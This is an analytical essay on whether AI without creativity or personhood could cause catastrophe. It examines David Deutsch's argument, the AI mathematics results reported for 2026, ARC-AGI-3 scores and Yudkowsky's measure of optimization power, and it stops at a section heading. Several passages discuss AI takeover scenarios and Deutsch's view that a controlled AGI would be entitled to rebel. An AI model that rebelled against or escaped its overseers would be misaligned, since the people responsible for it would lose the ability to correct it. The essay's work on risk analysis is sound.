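# Catastrophic AI risk without human-like creativity or personhood

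## The argument that AI without creativity is not a threat

Critical rationalism, the philosophy of Karl Popper (1902–1994), holds that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism: people guess at answers, look for errors in the guesses, and keep the ones that survive. On this view, nobody ever derives knowledge from data. Some critical rationalists conclude that AI systems cannot create new explanations, and therefore are not persons and threaten humanity no more than other new machines have. The best-known defender of this position is David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation.

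In Sana's 2025 podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Deutsch said that he writes perhaps twice as fast with the help of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and that AI could greatly speed up progress if people use it sanely. But he denies that these systems are on the way to becoming minds, for reasons that derive from Popper.

### Conjecture, criticism and explanation

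Popper once told a lecture audience to observe, and then waited. Nobody can follow that instruction, because a person with no problem in mind cannot tell which things in the room matter. Deutsch brought up the story in *The Deutsch Files I*, where the podcaster Brett Hall and the investor Naval Ravikant interviewed him, after Hall asked how a robot that wandered about gathering data would know which data were relevant. Popperians hold that the guess comes first and that observation is a way to criticise it.

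Bayesian updating is the rule for adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that it can only fine-tune or choose among the guesses someone already has, and cannot produce new ones.

The guesses that matter most to Deutsch are explanations. Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of why and how something happens, not just a rule or skill that works. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, the interviewer said that AI had discovered new antibiotics. Deutsch replied that the software had probably matched the properties of chemicals with those of cells or bacteria, which is useful but "not really explanatory knowledge".

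In *The Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with Naval (2024), Deutsch uses a comparison with evolution to argue that the distinction matters. Evolution also creates knowledge. The design of a pterodactyl's wing, for example, did not exist anywhere until it evolved. But evolution moves in small, blind steps, and every animal along the way has to survive. An engineer who wonders whether a tailplane would work better as a single piece can go straight to the new design and criticise it on paper, whereas making the same change in tiny increments would probably produce a series of aeroplanes that cannot fly. Evolution could also never produce a defence against asteroids, because they strike once in millions of years, too seldom to favour any animal that had half of a defence. People could build one because explanations let them reach a new design without passing through viable intermediate steps.

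The ability to create new explanatory knowledge is explanatory creativity, and Deutsch treats it as all-or-nothing. Whoever has it is a universal explainer, an entity that can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He supports this with a fact about computers: any machine with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. A human brain can therefore think whatever an artificial mind can think, given enough time and memory, and technology can supply both. So he expects no superintelligence that would stand to people as people stand to insects. (The universality of computers is a well-established result. That a mind able to explain some things can explain everything explicable is a further conjecture.)

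Deutsch calls any universal explainer a person, whether biological or artificial, and he uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an artificial person. Most people in the AI industry use AGI to mean a system that matches humans across most cognitive work. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI is near comes from this difference.

### Why Deutsch calls AI and AGI opposites

In his 2012 *Aeon Magazine* essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argued that the laws of physics imply that AGI is possible, but that the field had made no progress towards it in six decades. He blamed bad philosophy. Psychologists had largely given up behaviourism, which treats a mind as a set of responses to stimuli, but computer scientists who believed in induction (the idea that theories come from repeated observation) still hoped to reproduce human thought in a behaviourist way. Programmers specify ordinary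 software by the output it should give for each input, but they can't specify creativity this way, because anyone who could specify a new explanation in advance would already have it.

In the thread *[LINK] David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader disputed this history, replying that probabilistic graphical models, a family of methods for reasoning under uncertainty, had been a very important advance. Deutsch can grant that such methods are an advance in AI, since he thinks progress in AI does not lead to AGI.

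Deutsch's 2019 essay uses the chess engine as an illustration. Every chess position has a finite tree of continuations, and the engine's task is to find one that ends in checkmate or at least a draw. The tree is far too large to search completely. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to the branches likely to lead to that fixed goal. A human player can choose the most interesting move over the winning one, invent a new game, or decline to play at all. The engine plays so well because its designers have removed the capacity to consider such things. This is the reasoning behind the slogan that AI and AGI are almost opposites. Deutsch told TNO that AI must be obedient, whereas humans are fundamentally disobedient. In the conversation with Naval, Hall said that if OpenAI's programmers ever built a ChatGPT that refused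 to chat, it might well be an AGI, and they would throw it away as a failed program.

Deutsch uses "disobedient" almost as a technical term for a mind that chooses its own goals. A program that does the wrong thing has only malfunctioned. He told Naval that he had asked ChatGPT for a picture of Socrates among his friends, with the young Plato as a wrestler. Plato came out half naked, and further instructions failed to get him dressed. Hall joked that the program was disobedient. "If only," said Deutsch, who thought the program had failed to understand what he wanted. The distinction is fair, but it means that a system can be obedient in Deutsch's sense and still not do what its makers want.

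### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case runs like this.

1. An AGI would be a person.
2. Present AI systems lack explanatory creativity.
3. Scaling them up, with more data, more computing power and larger models, will not supply it.
4. People, who have explanatory creativity, can stop a system that lacks it before it does catastrophic harm.
5. An artificial person who grew up in an open society would be about as dangerous as a human.

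Premises 2 and 3 make up the creativity claim. Premise 4 supplies the safety inference, which is the step from that claim to the conclusion that systems without creativity cannot cause a catastrophe. Premises 1 and 5 cover the other kind of machine, an artificial person, which someone may build one day.

Deutsch gets premise 1 from Popper. If all new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, then every thinking entity must create it in fundamentally the same way. Understanding such an entity therefore requires the concepts people apply to each other, such as culture and morality. Deutsch means this literally, and he told Sana that an AGI would own the computer it runs on and that treating it as a slave would be a catastrophic mistake.

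Deutsch supports premise 2 with a theoretical reason and some experience. He argues that no definition can capture creativity, because a definition sets up a formal system and being creative means being able to step outside the system, as Kurt Gödel did when he proved that a formal system of arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. His experience is weaker evidence, because when he told Naval that he saw no creativity in chatbots, he had used only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models from 2022 and 2023. If nobody can define creativity, there is also no straightforward way to test for it, so Deutsch relies on Turing's supposition that people will know an AGI when they see one.

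He bases Premise 3 on the absence of a theory. He told Sana that the sign that AGI was coming would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. Ben Chugg, who hosts the Popperian podcast *Increments* with Vaden Masrani, gives a more technical argument in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. He is answering enthusiasts who argue that neural networks are universal function approximators, meaning that for any given function some network comes arbitrarily close to it, so if a brain computes a function, a network can do what a brain does. Chugg replies that the required network will often be exponentially large, and that the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, not that the networks engineers actually train will approximate the function.

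Deutsch accepts that creativity has already arisen once without anyone understanding it, through evolution, and this supports a decent reply to premise 3. A commenter in the same Deep Dish post argues that evolution selected for brains with generally useful algorithms, and that reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward, could do the same on a very large number of computer chips. Deutsch wonders whether one could evolve an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He calls the experiment potentially the most immoral in history, because of the suffering it would involve along the way, but he does not call it impossible. He also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. That must also apply to the claim that scaling will fail, so premise 3 is a conjecture, though possibly a good one.

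Premise 4 is a reconstruction, since Deutsch tends to assert the conclusion without stating the step that leads to it. He told Naval that he cannot take seriously any threat to civilisation from outside, and he listed AIs alongside dictators and terrorists. His reasoning seems to rest on his view of knowledge. Among stars and galaxies, he told Sana, big and energetic things push small ones around. Knowledge reverses this, so a person with a stone axe can fell a tree many times her weight. The sun is immensely larger than humanity, yet it is a "dumb beast" whose behaviour people can predict a billion years ahead. By the same reasoning, people could work out how a machine without creativity behaves, however strong or fast it is, and then think of something it has no answer to. Deutsch adds that even a human mind deals badly with unforeseen difficulties when someone has forced its creativity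 into a single channel.

This argument concerns what people can do in principle. In the asteroid example, only explanatory knowledge could deflect the asteroid, but it will still hit if it arrives before anybody has built a deflector. Deutsch told TNO that the risks of AI are not "apocalyptic" and resemble those of any new technology, and he recalled the locomotive that killed a Member of Parliament at an early public demonstration. But he wanted proper supervision and immediate intervention when errors occur, especially at first. He also conceded that rules do not completely control AIs, because nobody knows what rules to give them.

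For premise 5, Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child. He argues that an AGI whose makers controlled it by reward and punishment would be morally entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some would. He thinks AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that the remedy is to give them full rights and membership of the culture, as works for humans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that software is too invulnerable to punish because it can always restore itself from a copy. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, which the AGI would have to share or buy, and that courts could fine a criminal AGI. He adds that the law has learned to cope with much the same problem in gangster bosses who send out minions to take the blame.

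On speed, Deutsch told Sana that an AGI on fast hardware is simply an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too. Some work will not go faster anyway. An astronomer who needs three years of satellite data, for example, has to wait three years. But he accepts that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking.

### Who holds which premises

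Deutsch still believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, according to the description of *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview from February 2026. It is less clear what would change his mind about present systems. He told Naval that he would be wrong if chatbots proved the Riemann conjecture, a famous open problem about prime numbers. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested another test: a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked the problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch accepted this as convincing evidence. A machine might pass either test before anyone had a theory of how it thinks, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence that the theory must come first.

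Hall's views are the closest to Deutsch's in the group. He ties personhood to both creativity and disobedience, arguing that a new idea in physics means rejecting part of the accepted one. He has since recorded a series of videos criticizing *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI takeover.

Masrani and Chugg disagree about premise 5. In the exchange that Deep Dish reproduces, Masrani says that a human with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, and that experiments slow everyone equally because they require shipping containers and raw materials. He argues that the large jump came with the computer, so the remaining difference between a person with a supercomputer and an AGI is small. Chugg replies that people still do most of their creative thinking in their heads, "at the speed of meat", and that if one copied the Earth and gave everyone on the copy a silicon brain, the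 two societies would soon diverge. Chugg has the stronger argument. Deutsch's example of the mathematician also supports him, because a laptop speeds up her calculations but not her conjectures.

The most interesting witness is Richard Meadows, a writer who took up the fear of superintelligence around 2016, lost it after reading Deutsch, and explained why in 2025 on his blog Deep Dish. He separates three things that people tend to run together. Intelligence is the ability to solve a broad range of problems. Agency is the pursuit of one's own goals. Creativity is what Deutsch means by it, the ability to come up with new explanatory knowledge. Meadows's examples fall out like this:

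| | Intelligence | Agency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | in a narrow domain | no | no |
| ChatGPT | yes | no | no |
| Amoeba | barely | yes | no |
| Human | yes | yes | yes |

Deutsch holds that a program either obeys or is a person, but the amoeba in the table neither obeys nor is a person. Accepting that AI lacks creativity therefore does not commit anyone to accepting that it lacks agency. Meadows does think that LLMs lack agency, but he needs a separate argument for it. Living things, he says, act to keep variables such as blood pressure within bounds, and a language model has no such variables to maintain. After several hundred readers had responded, he described that argument in Deep Dish as a strong hunch.

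He has also become less confident in the rest, writing on Deep Dish that his faith in Deutsch's ideas "has been wavering lately". He still accepts premises 1 to 3. On premise 5, he now agrees with Chugg about speed, and he is unsure that universal explainers are safe to be around, given that humans have bred and killed, by his estimate, about two trillion animals in factory farms. By the end of the follow-up, he had moved slightly back towards the people who fear AI and endorsed the precautionary principle, which Deutsch rejects.

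Some people outside the school accept parts of the argument but not its conclusion. In *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AI still lacks true creativity. His test is whether a model given only the evidence Einstein had could rediscover relativity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* that he never believed scaling would yield real intelligence, so he accepts something very like premise 3. He still asks how people could keep power forever over entities more capable than themselves. His question is about the AGI that would follow further breakthroughs, so it challenges premise 5 but not premise 4.

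### Catastrophe, extinction and the test of premise 4

Meadows ended his first essay by listing harms he still expected from AI without agency or creativity. They included scams, a painful upheaval in employment, and malicious people whose reach AI would multiply a hundredfold, perhaps also making them much more able to make bioweapons. He wrote on Deep Dish that things would get crazy, but not "extinction-level crazy".

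For the safety inference, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of the 1918 influenza or the Second World War. Extinction is the extreme case, and an argument that rules it out may not rule out any lesser catastrophe. Writers on both sides shift between the two terms. Deutsch told Sana that he sees no danger to civilisation but that slowing down would be a catastrophe, by which he meant lost progress. Even in the 2019 essay, he attributes today's existential dangers to weapons held by the enemies of civilisation, so he does not think technology is harmless whoever holds it.

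Sonnie Bailey, one of Meadows's readers, raised a problem for premise 4 in a comment that Deep Dish reprints. Bailey argued that an AI could make it much easier to engineer a catastrophic pathogen without having any intent or creativity of its own. Meadows agreed that such risks are serious and said that criticizing the superintelligence story does not make them less so. But if Bailey is right, a person can accept everything Deutsch says about minds and still expect a catastrophe.

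To find out, we can grant premises 2 and 3 in full and examine premise 4 one threat model at a time. A threat model is a stated causal route from an AI system to a harm. For each route, we can ask whether any step requires the machine to create a new explanation and, if none does, whether people would notice and respond in time. How much we concede by granting the premises depends on what "creativity" means, since the claim may be about how AI produces its outputs, its ability to originate theories, or its competence at problems nobody prepared it for.

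## How much the creativity claim rules out

Suppose a program searches for mathematical proofs by starting from the axioms and generating possible next steps. It uses a score to decide which lines to follow and runs each finished attempt through a checker. After a week it prints a correct proof of a theorem nobody had proved before. Whether this counts against the creativity claim depends on what the claim means.

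On the process reading, the claim is about how AI produces its outputs. The program generated candidates and kept those that passed, and it would have worked the same way whether the theorem was trivial or famous. Someone who holds this reading can say the program lacks creativity without looking at the proof.

On the novelty reading, the creativity claim is that AI cannot originate a new explanatory theory. An AI's proof of a theorem refutes this claim if it introduces a new kind of mathematical object that shows why the theorem is true, but not if it only combines lemmas from textbooks. Somebody has to read the proof to find out which it does.

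On the competence reading, AI fails at problems that its makers did not anticipate and its training did not cover. Whether a program's success counts against this claim depends on the program's history. The success is consistent with the claim if the makers tuned the score for theorems of exactly this type, but it is evidence against the claim if they built the program for algebra and it has just settled a problem in geometry.

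### The dilemma

The process reading is not about outputs, so no output can refute it, and it places no limit on what a system can do. Proof search is an extreme example. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a checker can tell whether a given string is a valid proof. A program that runs through every possible string in order of length will eventually reach a proof of every theorem that has one. It is hard to think of a less creative process. The method is impractical only because there are too many strings to check. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^1000, or about 10^1699, strings of length 1,000. What a real program can prove depends on how well it narrows the search, which cannot be inferred from the remark that it "only searches".

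Deutsch's comment to TNO about antibiotics concerns how the software worked. He may well be right, but the drugs kill bacteria either way. Evolution produced the plague without any explanatory knowledge.

Deutsch's account of evolution suggests the reply that a process can limit what it produces. Evolution, for example, can only produce designs whose intermediate steps were all viable. But a program that tries out designs on a computer can pass through any number of useless ones. It may have other limits, and the way to find them is to see what it fails at, which brings us to the competence reading.

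If the competence reading were true, it would limit harm a good deal, because people could defeat a dangerous system with a move its makers had not foreseen. That is roughly what premise 4 needs. But a claim about what machines fail at can be tested, which a follower of Popper can hardly object to, and it may hold for one year's models but not the next year's. Critical rationalists cannot both defend the creativity claim on the process reading whenever an AI succeeds at something and use the competence reading to conclude that people are safe.

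Critical rationalists have a better answer in the novelty reading, on which AI can extend a known framework but cannot found a new one. The history of astronomy illustrates the difference. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and observers found Neptune close to that place. He later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only once Einstein had replaced Newton's theory of gravity, and no search for planets would have led to the new theory. Critical rationalists can say that AI systems are very good at solving problems like that of Uranus, but would keep looking for a planet to explain Mercury's orbit and never replace Newton's theory.

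This is a substantial claim, and one can check it by examining what AI systems produce. It is less clear how much safety it provides, because a system confined to Newton's framework could still have found Neptune. On the novelty reading, the claim rules out only harms that require a new framework.

### What Deutsch would accept

Deutsch's exchange with Altman, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025, gives some indication of which reading he holds. Altman's GPT-8 had to solve quantum gravity and tell the story behind the work. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* reports his further condition that the result "still just looked like a language model output". Deutsch still agreed. So he does not hold the process reading in its pure form, since he would let an achievement and a story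 outweigh his view of how language models work.

Quantum gravity tests novelty because general relativity and quantum theory do not fit together, and many physicists expect that reconciling them will take a new framework. The demand for a story is a separate requirement. Deutsch later explained it by saying that we know from people's histories that they are general intelligences, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" (quoted in The Decoder). In his view, turning a given motivation into actions, or a prompt into output, is not what makes thinking human.

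If creativity requires choosing one's own motivations, a machine could solve every problem people set it, including quantum gravity, and still not be creative. This makes the creativity claim even less relevant to danger, because a machine that never chooses a motivation can still act on one that somebody gives it. A machine's account of why it picked a problem is also hard to check. A language model can write a convincing account whether or not it is true, so an examiner would need some way to compare it with what happened in the system.

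### The mathematics of 2026

Nobody has reported an AI that solved quantum gravity, but there is now a good deal of evidence from mathematics about the novelty reading, nearly all of it from one six-month period.

*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement about the unit distance problem to 20 May 2026. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Arrangements based on a square grid give slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that do. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Erdős had shown that the count cannot exceed the order of n^(3/2).

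OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model and that outside mathematicians checked the proof. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, published a companion paper that credits the theorem to the model and gives a simplified and somewhat generalized version of its argument. One of the nine, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation (quoted in Kucharski, *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*).

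The people closest to the work thought the model had not created a new explanation. It used familiar tools, although their use on this problem appears to be new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several of the experts OpenAI had consulted said that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been a richer result, because such proofs usually need new insights that carry over to other problems.

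Deutsch's public response was a one-word comment, "Amazing," beneath Gowers's post about the proof. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, came across the comment while reading the post aloud in his livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. Shapira had asked Deutsch directly whether the proof was new knowledge, and two days after the announcement he was still waiting for an answer. Someone could find the result amazing on any of the three readings, so the comment does not show that Deutsch changed his mind.

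On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can break down in a finite time by developing a singularity, a point at which the equations "blow up".

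The Week's *Proof* reports that a swarm of 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on the proof, and relays a complaint from *Wired* that OpenAI had used brute force. The complaint is fair in a sense, and it fits the picture of search within a known framework. But 10,000 agents searching blindly for 88 hours would get nowhere near a proof of this kind, so something was guiding the search very well.

Some of that guidance may have come from people. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been trying for months to solve the problem, and they say the proof drew on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, the result is weaker evidence of what the model can come up with on its own.

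OpenAI published its proof both as a paper and as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not match the paper, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

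The next release, on 6 October, was much larger. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, and the most important concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all its nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is that these zeros all stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1.

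Human experts have worked through this proof, unlike the other AI proofs of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts, but this one uses only old concepts and hidden connections between them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

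A critical rationalist can fairly claim this as a success for the novelty reading, because the most important AI proof that people had understood by then stayed within the known framework. But it also makes the novelty reading less useful as a protection. The experts had wrongly judged that solving the problem would require going beyond that framework. Anyone who says AI can't cause some catastrophe because it would take a new theory is making the same kind of judgement, usually about a field with less exact knowledge than number theory.

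A synthesis of old ideas may also be a new explanation. Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity before Einstein's 1905 paper, and Einstein's contribution was to explain why they hold. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck treats it as an open question whether scientific progress is more than clever recombination with some reasoning added. Deutsch would say that it is, but he also holds that nobody can define creativity, and without a definition it is hard to say which recombinations count as creative.

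Recombination is at least different from retrieval, though outsiders can confuse the two. Bubeck once announced that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems. The models had mostly found them by searching the literature, but many people thought he meant new proofs. By the time of the interview, he said, the models had produced more than ten new solutions.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the AI's proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle, and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. It withheld all 1,147 pages of the third result, a proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics rests on sound mathematics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. Until others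 can read that proof, the result is only OpenAI's claim.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. According to the report in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof also covers the stronger generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean but no readable text, because Claude's attempts at one came to more than 250,000 pages.

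The confirmation came within about a day and gave the proof much better support than most human proofs get in their first week. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers reached "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

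Deutsch had told Naval that he would be wrong if chatbots proved the Riemann conjecture. He could reasonably say that no chatbot has yet done so by itself. Alpöge's expertise played a major role in the repeated attempts to get closer to the result with Claude, although he writes that Claude left him behind towards the end. Almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, but they stop short of the full hypothesis. Still, this objection is too narrow to support much, given how far the human share of the work fell within a few months. When the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimization theory, he still had to catch its errors and steer it over three evenings. In Popper's terms, ChatGPT supplied many of the conjectures and Ryu much of the criticism, but with Lean, a program can do a large part of the criticism too.

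Nobody knows yet whether the Riemann proof contains a new explanation. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao of UCLA, who had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. A new type of mathematics would refute the novelty reading, but a new connection would leave the argument about synthesis unresolved. There are hints of both. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", which suggests an enormous synthesis, but the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will help explain the proof's "new ideas".

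Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others are still checking. If it is correct, mathematicians may soon be able to compare it with the machine's proof and see whether the two took different routes.

For now, people know that the hypothesis is true but not why. By Deutsch's definition that is not explanatory knowledge, or at least no human has it. He could say that the explanation will come into existence when mathematicians work through the code and understand it. That position is coherent, but it is a problem for the safety inference, because it means a machine can produce a very important correct result before any explanation exists, and the same could be true of a working weapon.

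Critical rationalists have another reply, which follows Deutsch's remark about choosing motivations. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) points out that people gave the machines the problems and the record of earlier work on them. Bernhard Riemann had to see that the zeros of the zeta function were worth asking about.

Less than a week after the proof, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström replies that this moves the goalposts, and that current systems could hardly pass such a test whatever their abilities. An open problem gains that kind of prestige over years, as people try and fail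 to solve it, and the best models have been capable of independent research for less than a year.

He is right that the test is unfair to new systems, but that does not show they would pass a fair one. AI may be superb at solving problems but bad at posing them, or hardly anyone may have asked it to pose them. The evidence so far fits both explanations equally well. Either way, the point does little to support the inference that AI is safe, because people who want to do harm can choose the problem themselves.

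### Unfamiliar problems

In mathematics, the past year's evidence has gone against the competence reading. Bubeck recalled that only 18 months earlier, 80 percent of the mathematicians in the room at a conference thought scaled-up language models could never solve open research problems. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

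Still, mathematics is a favourable case, because the problems are clearly stated and a machine can often check the answers. *Understanding AI* considers the possibility that the skill does not carry over, and that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. The published successes are also a selection. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that OpenAI's model got the Erdős problem right in half of the repeated trials. But the company does not publish all the cases in which its model fails or gives a flawed proof, so outsiders cannot calculate an overall success rate.

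Some tests directly measure how models handle unfamiliar problems. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his team built one to test abstraction and prediction, using the mathematical theory of randomness to define what an ideal system could predict. Models had to continue short sequences and infer what had produced a given set of data. Some newer language models did worse than older ones, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). This is good evidence that progress is uneven, but the article dates from June, so it does not cover the models behind the autumn's results.

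The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 for the same purpose. It puts the player into small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve every environment. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent.

In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model can keep in its context as it plays. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which the foundation uses for every company's models and treats as the fair comparison. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses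 context-management features designed by OpenAI.

Better management of context is not a new explanation of anything, so if it is enough to raise the score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, most of the failures at the lower score came from poor context management rather than a lack of creativity. A critical rationalist can reply that OpenAI's engineers supplied what the model lacked, so the higher score partly reflects human foresight. But even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI fails whenever it meets something its makers did not prepare it for.

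The test is less informative about the novelty reading. To finish an environment, a player has to guess its rules and drop the guesses that fail, which looks like conjecture and criticism on a small scale. But a designer wrote those rules, and they are simple enough for people to discover in one sitting, so a model that finds them has learned something that was new only to the model. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

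For premise 4 to hold, a dangerous AI system must fail at the particular surprise people have prepared to stop it, not just at some unfamiliar problems. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness rose from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in about six months, so a weakness people find in one generation of models may be gone by the time they try to exploit it.

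## Optimization without understanding

An optimizer is a process that searches among possibilities and selects those that score well on some measure. Chess engines and programs that search for proofs are optimizers. Natural selection is one too, although it has no designer and understands nothing. The definition does not require understanding, so even if AI lacks creativity, how much an AI optimizer can do remains an open question.

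Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, proposed a way to measure this in *Optimization* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by how well they score. Count those that score at least as well as the outcome the process reached, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The power of the process, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

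power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each either up or down, and only one setting opens it. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings, so a process that opens the lock has reached one outcome in 1,048,576, which is 20 bits of optimization. If two settings opened it, opening it would count as 19 bits, because each doubling of the number of settings that work subtracts one bit.

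That calculation treats every setting as equally likely to come up by chance. If the owner carelessly leaves the switches in the right position one day in four, finding the lock open counts for only 2 bits. The number therefore depends on a baseline, an assumption about what would happen with no optimizer at work. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes this baseline in its formula as a default probability distribution, but one commenter thinks choosing the distribution is the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and expressing that difference in bits requires already knowing how likely tacos are in each place. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a similar difficulty about what counts as a random try. Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems.

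The measure also doesn't depend on novelty. Someone who tries every setting of the lock gets the same 20 bits as someone who deduces the right one from scratches on the casing. A reader called Toby gave a more extreme example in the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*. A program that outputs ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros. A few lines of code can do this. A program that outputs ten million digits that play as a pleasant song scores lower, because many more strings qualify, though the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be harder than the second for anyone guessing at random.

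Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next toss. The coin has a half chance of not coming up heads anyway, so the AI can never score more than about one bit. It would score one bit even if it vaporized the coin and then built a shell of machinery around the sun to keep checking that the coin was gone. A low score therefore doesn't show that an optimizer is safe, because the measure ignores what the optimizer does to reach its goal.

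The rough idea of optimization is more useful for the safety inference than a numerical measure of it. A process can reliably produce results that would almost never happen by default, and people can establish this without knowing whether anything inside it understands. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky writes that if someone insists an AI is mechanical and not really intelligent, and its actions then wipe out humanity, "you are still dead." This conditional does not show that such an AI is possible. He also says that an AI with only a weak ability to steer events could do little harm or good. How strong optimization can get without creativity is a factual question, and evidence from biology helps answer it.

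### The wolf and the dog

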